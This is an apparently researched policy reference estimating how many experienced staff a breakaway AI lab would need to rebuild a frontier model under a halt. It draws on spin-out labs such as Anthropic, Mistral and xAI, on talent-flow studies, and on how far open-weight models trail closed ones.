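A breakaway lab would have only part of this, and Arcee's experience suggests how much extra work that would mean. Its engineers started from TorchTitan, a free training program, and had to modify it heavily. Early test versions of PyTorch did not fully support their new Nvidia B300 chips and later ones ran slowly, so they tried one version after another until one worked. The data centre also took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs.

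Trinity Large is the closest public test of OpenAI's estimate. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and the first chat version of Trinity Large scored 87.2%. Arcee used roughly a fifteenth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and 13 of its people worked on the model daily. The similar scores are weak evidence that the two models are equally good, since MMLU's questions have been public for years and newer models may have seen them in training. Still, the comparison suggests that OpenAI's estimate is about right for a core team copying a model nearly three years old. Including seven people from Prime Intellect and 30 from DatologyAI, the total for Trinity Large was 50.

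Lambert's estimate for post-training is similar. Tülu 3 had more than 20 authors, and he thinks two to four focused engineers could apply its methods. Both estimates come from people who did the original work, and people who have solved a problem tend to forget how much they had to learn first. But a breakaway lab would hire people with that experience, so the estimates fit it better than they would fit a group of newcomers.

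### How many people could lead the work

Published estimates of how many people in the world can build a leading model range from about 100 to just under 1,000, and none comes from a survey.

The lowest figure is in Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI. He writes that an accomplished but unnamed technologist once told him that "maybe 100 people in the world" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He adds that the number has since grown, though few people can push the frontier further. The figure is therefore one person's undated guess, as another person remembered it. It also suits the essay's argument that AI staff have more power over their companies than people think.

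The other two go back to Naveen Rao, who sold his start-up MosaicML to the software company Databricks for $1.3 billion in 2023 and then ran AI there. The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future* repeats his remark that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train cutting-edge models. The figure of 1,000 comes from a 2024 interview in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started*. The interviewer supplied the number, asking whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, and Rao answered "Yeah." He was recruiting for Databricks at the time, in competition with OpenAI, Google and others, and he cited the shortage to explain why pay was so high.

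Scher and colleagues' guess that a few hundred people at the top companies are critical falls in the same range. These estimates may all be roughly right about how many people could lead the development of a new frontier model. But a breakaway lab would first be rebuilding an old one, and many more people have experience with that. Meta lists over 200 core contributors for Llama 3 alone, and every company in the table has others. Probably thousands of people have worked on the core of at least one large model.

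Rao made a similar distinction in The Verge. He expected the supply of people who can build and run the infrastructure to grow, but compared finding a top researcher to "looking for LeBron James." He also described a programmer from his first company who later joined OpenAI and whose code, he said, saved $4 billion. If he is even partly right, headcount is a crude measure, because a few exceptional people could matter more to a breakaway lab than dozens of competent ones.

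### A team, function by function

The figures below are this reference's own estimates of how many people a breakaway lab would need. They assume that the lab already has chips, cannot hire a company such as DatologyAI, and wants to match the best model that existed when the agreement began. They leave out managers, lawyers, security guards and the people who buy the chips.

In the low case, the lab has a few thousand chips and uses public data and free software wherever it can. That is close to Trinity Large's scale, so the low total is a minimum for training a good large model and may well be too small to reach the old frontier. In the high case, the lab has tens of thousands of chips and builds most things itself.

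| Function | Staff, low | Staff, high | Must have done it before, low | Must have done it before, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 8 | 30 | 2 | 6 |
| Pre-training | 6 | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| Systems (training software) | 6 | 25 | 3 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | 10 | 40 | 3 | 12 |
| Evaluation | 4 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Cluster operations | 5 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **39** | **150** | **13** | **46** |

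The high figure for data is the size of DatologyAI's team. The low one assumes that the lab starts from a public dataset, and Lambert thinks a newcomer could do this and get only slightly worse results. The range for pre-training extends on either side of 14, the number of people whom Bhagia and colleagues credit with Olmo 3's architecture, infrastructure and training methods. In a small lab, systems work needs about as many people as pre-training, but it needs more on a very large cluster, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5.

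Post-training gets the most people because it has grown the most. Olmo 3 credits 16 people with post-training methods and infrastructure, and INTELLECT-3's team of 22 also built its own training software. Atkins expects the next gains to come from more practice tasks, with labs going from about ten environments to a hundred. Someone has to write and check each one. Four people could be enough to start evaluation if the lab tracks as few tests as the Tülu team did, but it would need more to track as many as frontier labs do.

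Operating a cluster with one person on duty at all times takes at least five people. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, which comes to 4.2 people before allowing for holidays and illness. Olmo 3 also credits five people with setting up and supporting its computers.

Five of the 35 people in Olmo 3's four technical roles are listed in two of them. A very small lab could reduce the low total by having people fill more than one role, but its staff would be tired by the end of a long run.

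### Who can learn on the job

The last two columns are the least certain part of the estimate. They count the people who make judgement calls, such as deciding when to stop a run. A good programmer can learn to clean data, write practice tasks or replace faulty machines in a few months, especially with an experienced colleague to ask.

Arcee is the best evidence for a smaller number. The company had never pre-trained anything like Trinity Large, and its staff learned in about six months by training smaller models first. Early in the big run, after about a trillion tokens, the model began sending too much of its work to a few experts, others collapsed, and the loss stopped improving. The engineers lowered the learning rate and tried two other changes, which each helped for a while. With little time left, they made six changes at once, including a new balancing method that they had only briefly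 tested at very small scale. The run recovered and finished in 33 days, but they never found out which changes had worked.

The gamble was reasonable on a $20 million project. On a run costing a hundred times as much, a team might not survive if the gamble failed, and would have learned little if it succeeded. Someone who had seen the same failure before could have saved Arcee some of those first days, and perhaps told the team which change to try first. Arcee did have some help of this kind, since its partners at Prime Intellect had just worked on INTELLECT-3.

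Inexperience seems to have cost Databricks more. When it released its open model DBRX in 2024, it said the training run had cost $10 million. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, later admitted spending about $20 million on the cluster, of which only $4 million went on the run that produced the model. Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI* attributes the other $16 million to downtime and beginners' mistakes. But the final run's 20% share is within the range that Denain and Wu found at other companies. Their figures include trials for other models, so the comparison is rough, but some of the $16 million may be the normal cost of finding out what works.

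These cases suggest that 13 experienced people could plausibly be enough for a lab at Trinity Large's scale, and possibly more than enough. There is no example of a team succeeding at frontier scale with so few experienced people. The low case also leaves the lab with only one experienced person in evaluation and one in cluster operations, so it could lose all its know-how in either area if one person resigned. The 13 would also be more effective if they had already worked together.

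These numbers are small compared with the pool a breakaway lab could recruit from. If Scher and colleagues' "few hundred" critical people means 300, the low case would take 4% of them and the high case 15%. The lab could also recruit from the rest of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. The 46 people in the high case are less than 1% of that total.

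## What happened to teams that left to start new labs

Since 2021 several groups have left leading labs, raised money and trained large models of their own, which is part of what a breakaway lab would do. Their records can help check the estimate of 13 to 46 experienced people, because the number of veterans differs from team to team. Money, chips and timing differ too, so it is hard to tell what caused the results.

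### Anthropic, Mistral and xAI

Dario Amodei, who had run research at OpenAI, left with a group of colleagues and started Anthropic in early 2021. By December the company had raised $124 million and published a paper on experiments with models of up to 52 billion weights, less than a third of GPT-3's size. Eight of the paper's 22 authors had also been among the 31 on the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic finished a version of its first product, Claude, in mid-2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. Anthropic first had a good claim to having the best model in the world in March 2024, with Claude 3 Opus. By then it had hundreds of staff, and Amazon and Google had agreed to invest up to $6 billion.

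Mistral moved faster but aimed lower. Arthur Mensch, from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Meta, founded it in Paris in April 2023 and had raised €105 million by June. Their first model, released in September, had only 7 billion weights but beat a Meta model almost twice its size on standard tests. Its paper lists 18 authors, four of whom were also among the 14 on Meta's first Llama paper. Mistral has released many good models since then, but none has been the best available.

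Elon Musk set up xAI in March 2023 and announced it in July with 11 co-founders, most of them from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Its first model, Grok-1, came out that November and scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on most tests. xAI reached the frontier in February 2025 with Grok 3. By then it had raised about $12 billion and built a data centre in Memphis that opened with 100,000 chips.

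Under a halt, a breakaway lab would only have to match the best model that existed when its founders left. For Mistral and xAI that model was GPT-4, which came out within weeks of their founding. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Mistral's second large model scored 84% in July 2024, and xAI's Grok-2 scored 87.5% that August. One test is a crude measure, but these scores suggest that both labs roughly matched GPT-4 after 15 to 17 months. xAI took about 23 months to match the best models available at the time, and Mistral has never done so.

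### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another OpenAI researcher. According to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, SSI raised $1 billion within four months, and a $5 billion investment from the chipmaker Nvidia has since brought its total to $8 billion. It still had no product or revenue in July 2026, when, as Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported, it announced that Nvidia's money would increase its compute tenfold within a year. Levy summed up the company's approach: "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer." ("Cracked" is slang for extremely skilled.)

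FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts by a forecasting company, puts SSI's staff at around 50 and finds only two people there whom public records confirm as former senior staff of the three biggest labs. SSI is therefore the best available test of what a few veterans can do with a lot of money, but it has published no model in more than two years. Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* quotes Nvidia as saying it invested after getting unusual access to SSI's research. Nvidia also profits when SSI buys more chips, so its judgement of that research is weak evidence.

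Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her, according to Verdict, and raised $2 billion. The lab released its first model, Inkling, 17 months later, in July 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Inkling* that the model has 975 billion weights, uses 41 billion of them for each token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for Trinity Large, training took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half of GPT-4's estimated total and 11 times the cap in the draft agreement.

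Thinking Machines told customers that its model Inkling was not the strongest available, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The lab pre-trained it from scratch, but used data generated by other companies' open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. FutureSearch reports that Inkling ranked thirteenth among roughly a hundred models on a widely used index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Thinking Machines had lost one co-founder to Meta in October 2025, and another co-founder and its chief technology officer in January 2026. It still finished the model, so enough of the know-how must have remained, but outsiders can't tell how much better or earlier the model would have been if those people had stayed.

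### Meta buys a team

Meta comes closest to showing how much people alone matter, because it already had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips. It also had many of the people who built Llama 3, but its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. The version Meta entered in a popular ranking differed from the one it released, and it never released the largest model in the family.

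Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by hiring. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg's first list of recruits named 11 researchers, seven of them from OpenAI. Gross soon joined from SSI and Andrew Tulloch from Thinking Machines, in both cases after Meta had failed to buy the company, according to Verdict. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites reports that Meta offered leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million each, and notes that Meta laid off more than 600 people from its AI division in October 2025.

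The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg announced the group. It was much stronger than Llama 4, but Meta acknowledged that it lagged in coding and in long tasks for AI agents. Meta has not taken the lead since, and FutureSearch lists it with Google and xAI among companies that "can't keep up" with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nine months is quick for an organisation that had just failed, and it is good evidence that know-how moves with people. But besides hiring, Meta bought a large share in a data company, reorganised its teams and kept adding chips. The team behind Llama 4 also had chips and experience, which fits Lambert's view that Meta's problem was how its people worked together. If so, the recruits may have helped partly because they had the authority to do things differently. The founders of a breakaway lab would have that authority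 from the start.

The table compares the six teams, counting months from each lab's founding, or from mid-2025 for Meta's group. The "starting frontier" is the best model that existed when the count began.

| Team | Experienced people at the start | Money before first model | Months to first model | Months to match starting frontier | Months to current frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | 8 GPT-3 authors and others | $124 million | About 11, unreleased | At most 26 | About 38 |
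| Mistral (2023) | 4 Llama authors and others | €105 million | 5 | About 15 | Not reached |
| xAI (2023) | 11 founders besides Musk | Undisclosed | 8 | About 17 | About 23 |
| SSI (2024) | At least 2 senior people | $8 billion so far | None published | Unknown | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines (2025) | About 20 from OpenAI | $2 billion | 17 | Probably 17 or fewer | Not reached |
| Meta's new group (2025) | At least 13 recruits | Meta's own funds | 9 | Probably 9 or fewer | Close, but not leading |

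The five teams that published something each had between four and about 20 known veterans, closer to the low case of 13 than to the high case of 46. These counts are minimums because public lists are incomplete, and every team hired more before it made much progress.

### Twenty-nine new labs, few after the frontier

These are only the best-known companies. In October 2026 The Economist counted 29 "neolabs", new companies that put research ahead of products, founded over two years. Singh, who summarises the count, puts their combined funding at $23 billion and adds that fewer than 35% (at most ten) had released anything commercial. Just over half had published code, often only a research demonstration. Radical Ventures, which invests in AI start-ups, has a wider count of more than 40 labs and $40 billion over three years.

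The money is spread very unevenly. If The Economist's total includes all of SSI's $8 billion and Thinking Machines' $2 billion, the other 27 labs raised an average of about $480 million each. That is roughly what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024.

We also can't infer much about a lab's know-how from its lack of products, because many of these labs are not trying to build a frontier model. Flapping Airplanes wants to train models with far less data and compute, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs to build models that learn how the physical world works, because he does not think language models will lead to human-level AI. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* describes Humans&, which is working on AI that helps people collaborate, and Periodic Labs,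 which wants to automate scientific research.

FutureSearch forecast when six of the best-funded labs would first have a frontier model. It counted a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five on a recognised index or, for a lab that releases nothing, if independent experts judged it to be in that class. The median dates were April 2031 for SSI, October 2031 for Reflection AI and January 2032 for Thinking Machines. The other three labs, including AMI Labs, had medians between 2036 and 2039. The ranges are wide, with SSI's running from November 2027 to July 2039.

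Of these labs, Reflection AI is probably the most direct attempt to copy the leaders. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build an open model and has since grown from about 60 people to 230. FutureSearch says Reflection rents chips for $150 million a month. A year after raising the money, Reflection released Beam 1.0, which scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the fifth-best model scored 54. Inkling scores about 25 on the current version of the same index.

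These forecasts are one company's judgement, and its founder expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any neolab catches up. They also assume that the leading labs keep advancing, so the dates are little help in estimating how soon a lab could match a frontier that had stopped advancing.

### How know-how moves with a hire

When an experienced engineer changes jobs, the new employer gets her skills, her memory of what failed, and someone its other staff can question. Her old employer loses her time but keeps most of what she knew, because her colleagues know it too. OpenAI lost eight GPT-3 authors to Anthropic and still released GPT-4 two years later. A breakaway lab could therefore gain a great deal of know-how without the labs it came from losing much.

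Two large studies have tried to measure this effect across whole economies, using employment histories that Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, collects from sources such as online profiles. Wang and colleagues searched the job titles and descriptions in about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI terms, and identified about 1.2 million AI workers. They then traced which firms 3,502 listed American companies had hired from. For each company, they calculated the weighted average share of staff who worked on AI at the firms its recruits had left. They tested whether a higher average went with higher sales, after allowing for materials, capital and labour.

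The main estimate by Wang and colleagues implies that a company's sales would be about 0.35% higher if its recruits came from firms with twice the share of AI workers. The effect is small, but they point out that AI workers were only about 0.2% of all workers. Relative to that share, they put the effect at two to three times the one earlier studies found for ordinary IT staff.

They also found that the gain came mostly from hiring people who had worked at "flat" firms, with few layers of management, or at firms that ran many experiments. Recruits from such firms had held a wider range of duties. That would suit a breakaway lab, where one person may have to cover several functions. But Wang and colleagues measure flatness by dividing a firm's headcount by its number of job levels, which can be at most 12. A company with 60,000 staff and 12 levels scores 5,000, while a start-up with 60 staff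 and six levels scores 10. The measure may largely reflect size, so it is a poor guide to whether people from small or large labs bring more with them.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps moves between listed firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million job records. The top 10% of firms by hiring received 55.8% of AI recruits in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But about 27% of the American firms at the centre of the network dropped out of that group each year, compared with fewer than 10% in the network for other workers. Newcomers can therefore displace established employers, even though hiring is concentrated.

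Li and colleagues scored each firm higher if it attracted people from other high-scoring firms. When a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, its market value the next year was about 2.3% higher, after allowing for the number of AI staff. Firms whose scores jumped sharply were worth about 10% more in the following years than similar firms without a jump. The link with earnings was weaker and could be due to chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that investors and good recruits may both simply be drawn to firms with good prospects.

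Neither study examines a case close to rebuilding a frontier lab. Most of the workers they count as AI staff have never trained a large model, and they measure only publicly listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Li and colleagues also included only moves within a region, whereas a breakaway lab would depend on people moving between countries.

The spin-outs are more informative, because people usually left in groups. Anthropic got eight GPT-3 authors who had worked together, Mistral got four Llama authors, and Thinking Machines took about 20 people from one company. Such groups can bring some of the collective knowledge that Collins describes. Meta's recruits came from several labs and still produced a competitive model in nine months, which suggests that a lack of collective knowledge can be overcome, at least by a company that already has a large engineering staff.

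### Why a lab abroad would do worse

Former Google DeepMind staff started H Company in France in 2023. It raised $220 million, but three of its five founders have since left, according to Verdict. Inflection AI said in March 2024 that its newest model came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute, and within two weeks Microsoft had hired most of its staff. Inflection had the know-how but not enough customers to justify the cost of continuing. A government-backed breakaway lab might not need customers, so some commercial failures are weaker evidence against rebuilding a lab abroad than they seem. The labs people remember are mostly the ones that worked. Teams that failed technically probably never published anything, and nobody knows how many there were.

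All the successful teams could also buy what they lacked. Mistral had the least money and stayed furthest from the frontier. xAI needed about $12 billion and a vast data centre to reach the frontier. These cases show what experienced people can do when they can buy chips, which a country under export controls might not be able to do.

Above all, the spin-outs kept recruiting from their neighbours. California bans contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor, and most of the leading labs are within an hour's drive of one another. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the researcher Noam Shazeer left Google to co-found a chatbot company, returned in 2024 in a reported $2.7 billion deal, and announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. Days later the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic. Moves like these let a new lab fill a gap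 in its knowledge within weeks. A lab abroad would have to manage with the people who came at the start, unless it could persuade more people to emigrate.

Even well-funded neolabs close to the big labs find senior people scarce. FutureSearch forecast how many former senior staff of the three biggest labs each of six neolabs will have hired by August 2027. The median forecasts range from two to 14 and add up to 44, about as many as the 46 experienced people in this reference's high case. "Senior" is a stricter standard than having done the job before, but those 44 would be spread over six companies with billions of dollars between them, which suggests that a single lab abroad would struggle to gather 46.

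### Who would be willing to go

Any estimate of how many staff could be persuaded to leave is mostly guesswork, since no government has imposed a halt and no one has surveyed staff about leaving. The nearest evidence is a July 2026 letter calling for "pacing the frontier". *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed it or signed similar letters. People who publicly call for slower AI development seem unlikely to join a lab set up to escape a limit on it.

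Curi's other examples suggest that this feeling is strong among senior researchers, whom a breakaway lab would want most. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed his concerns. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best people. But signing a statement is easy, and researchers who want companies to slow down might still accept a job abroad if a government banned their current one. Researchers who have stayed silent don't necessarily oppose a slowdown, and they might not be willing to emigrate.

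Money would tempt some of them. At $200 million each, the lower end of what Meta reportedly offered, 13 people would cost $2.6 billion and 46 would cost $9.2 billion. A rich state could pay that, and SSI has raised nearly as much without selling anything. A halt would also weaken some of their reasons to stay, because many hold shares whose value depends on continued progress, and the work they enjoy would have stopped.

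Family, language and the risk of prosecution are reasons not to move. People who leave a lab today can go back, as Shazeer and Tulloch did, while someone who joined a breakaway lab might never work in a member country again. Researchers with roots in the host country would find the move easier, and many Chinese researchers have returned home. Governments could also stop key people from leaving.

If 1,000 of the top companies' roughly 5,000 technical staff refused on principle, the high case of 46 people would still be only about one in 90 of the rest. But the volunteers would have to cover every function from data to cluster operations and include some of the few people who can lead a large training run. Ten evaluation specialists could not start a lab, though one respected research leader who brought her own team might come close.

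## What papers and open weights already give away

A breakaway lab could fill some of the gaps in its staff with published work. Companies and universities have released methods, software, data and trained models, most of them free online. Some of this material is only months behind the frontier, and an agreement could not undo its release.

### Papers, code and data

Researchers publish general methods in papers. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI published influential scaling laws in 2020. A new team can learn from papers what to build, but often not whether an idea still helps in a very large model. Academics can rarely afford to test this, and people at the big labs have little reason to share what they have found.

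A technical report covers one model, so it is closer to a recipe, but the level of detail depends on the company. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size and the share of each source in the training data, about 60% of which was filtered web pages. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it left out the size, hardware, compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The fullest reports, such as the one by Sirovatka and colleagues on Trinity Large, now come from labs that also release their weights. A team with a report like that can copy the final settings, but if its chips or data are different, it won't know which settings to change.

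Free programs such as TorchTitan and Nvidia's Megatron-LM do much of the mechanical work, including spreading a model over many chips and saving checkpoints. They fall short on very large or unfamiliar clusters, as Arcee found. Companies also tend to publish the code that runs a model but not the code that trained it. Of the 95 most notable models of 2025, 80 came out without training code, according to the news site AlgeriaTech's summary of Stanford University's annual report on AI.

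Open datasets are now big enough for serious pre-training. FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024, contains 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text, nearly as many as the 17 trillion used to train Arcee's Trinity Large. Arcee still needed a specialist company to filter its data and generate more. Public data for post-training is scarcer.

A few projects publish almost everything. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists EleutherAI and BigScience, the group behind BLOOM, among them. The Allen Institute is similarly open with its Olmo models. A newcomer could learn a great deal from these projects, but only about models well behind the frontier.

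### What comes with the weights

Open weights are more useful to a new lab than any paper, because they are the result of the whole process. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026. That is nearly six times the cap in the draft agreement. By the cost formula in the first section, a run of that size takes about 6.4 million chip-hours and costs about $13 million, not counting trials, but anyone can download the finished model for free.

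The lab could run the model immediately, and no supplier could cut it off. Nobody controls access to open models, which also makes their safeguards easy to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The largest open models need a lot of hardware, however. In a September 2026 report, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, recommends 64 or more AI chips for Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model. Mozilla says most people who hold the weights can't run them. A breakaway lab with 3,000 chips could run more than 40 copies at 64 chips each.

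Engineers can also study an open model's files, which show how many layers and experts it has and how large each part is, details OpenAI withheld for GPT-4. Developers usually keep the training data secret. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full data recipe. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, criticised Mistral for withholding the training data when it released Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion weights.

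A breakaway lab starting from open weights would need its own data and training code only when it wanted to build a bigger model. Staff who had built datasets and training code before would be most valuable at that point. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights alone don't give people what they need to use, study, share and modify an AI system, which overstates the problem for such a lab.

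### Starting from someone else's model

A new lab can skip pre-training and apply its own post-training to the best open model. Prime Intellect did this to make INTELLECT-3, and the Tülu team did it starting from Llama 3.1. Skipping pre-training leaves more chip time for post-training, which probably helps explain why INTELLECT-3 did so much better at mathematics than the first chat version of Trinity Large. In the low case of this reference's staffing estimate, the lab could do without the six pre-training staff and much of the data work. Three of those six are experienced, so it would need about 10 experienced people instead of 13.

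The shortcut has limits. Post-training mostly teaches a model to make better use of what it learned in pre-training, rather than adding new knowledge. The lab could continue pre-training with fresh text, but it wouldn't know which text the model had already been trained on, and careless further training can damage existing skills. It also couldn't easily change the model's size or basic design, which the developers chose for their own chips and budget.

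Some open-weight models are harder to build on because their developers don't release the base model, the version before post-training. OpenAI released only the post-trained version of gpt-oss-120B, so anyone who builds on it starts with OpenAI's choices about how it should answer.

Epoch AI expects that labs with little compute will probably still have to build their own reinforcement learning environments and do the training themselves, even if they borrow heavily from stronger models. A lab that did all of this well would still be starting from a model behind the frontier.

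### How far open models trail

Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025. Its newer estimate is four months, for 1 January to 28 May 2026. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

For each date, Epoch AI takes the highest-scoring open model so far and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The time between the two dates is that day's lag, and the published figure is the average lag over all the days.

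"Clearly better" needs a definition because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI draws many random samples from its test results and recalculates the scores each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous, and the average lag would be six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the older leader's.

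Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Kimi's score was still lower, so under the stricter rule the lag was at least five months on the day of release. Under the generous rule, the gap of about two points may count as a tie, which would make the lag shorter.

The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. That suggests four months is nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle.

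Epoch AI gives two more reasons to think so. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers optimise harder for the public tests. The leading labs also don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't score them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly.

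Epoch AI has published narrower estimates since May. One, on its *Open-weight models* page, comes from a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Another, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on hacking tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests. Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that rates models by how long people take to do the tasks that the models complete half the time.

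The newest overall figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index for comparing models over time.

| Measured by | What the tests cover | Period or date | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
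| Epoch AI | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI | Hacking | Model from June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General capability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

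On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew daily because no better open model appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024. A Llama model of the same size compares much less favorably on WeirdML, a test made up of unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, by the WeirdML team, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. A single test can also understate the gap. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the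 Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research test.

The gap between open and closed models seems to widen on longer tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model by Z.ai, matched a closed model from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but on long attacks against simulated networks it matched only a closed model from seven months earlier.

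A breakaway lab that began on the day of a halt could therefore download a model roughly three to eight months behind the best public one. That is a smaller handicap than the 12 months in this reference's toy catch-up calculation. But the lab could not count on advancing from there as fast as Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which have their own teams and chips. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot AI of training on Claude's outputs.

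### Knowing that it can be done

A follower also benefits from knowing that a goal is reachable. The best-documented case involves AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It beat every rival by a wide margin at CASP14, an international contest, in late 2020, but DeepMind did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, academics led by David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, their own system for the same task.

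Epoch AI has pieced together what outside researchers knew about AlphaFold 2. They knew that it compared related protein sequences using attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, that a single network went from the sequences to the finished shape, and that the last part of that network handled a molecule consistently whichever way it was turned. They did not know the exact architecture, the error measures DeepMind had trained it to reduce, or its training tricks.

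With that little information, they came close within about seven months. On a standard measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on the contest's proteins, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Training RoseTTAFold took four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, or about 43,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that this was half the compute used for AlphaFold 2.

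Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners broke that barrier soon after Roger Bannister did in 1954. A lab that knows a goal is possible will spend more to reach it, and even a vague description of the method that worked rules out most alternatives. Several companies copied OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months.

Rebuilding a frontier language model would be harder because each attempt takes far more computing. A final run of 43,000 chip-hours costs less than $100,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so a university can afford many failed attempts. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's takes about 150 times as long on the same number of chips, even though newer chips do far more per hour. Baker's laboratory had also worked on protein structure for more than twenty years.

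The last ten points took longer. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights and the code to run it in July 2021, but no training code. In 2022 another academic group published OpenFold, a model it had trained from scratch to about the same accuracy. The group had DeepMind's paper and the finished model to compare against, and still needed about a year. A breakaway lab's founders would know far more about their target than either group did, because some of them would have helped build it.

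### Whether the leading labs publish less

OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). It released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smaller versions. It withheld GPT-3's weights but described the training data, and by GPT-4 it was withholding nearly everything.

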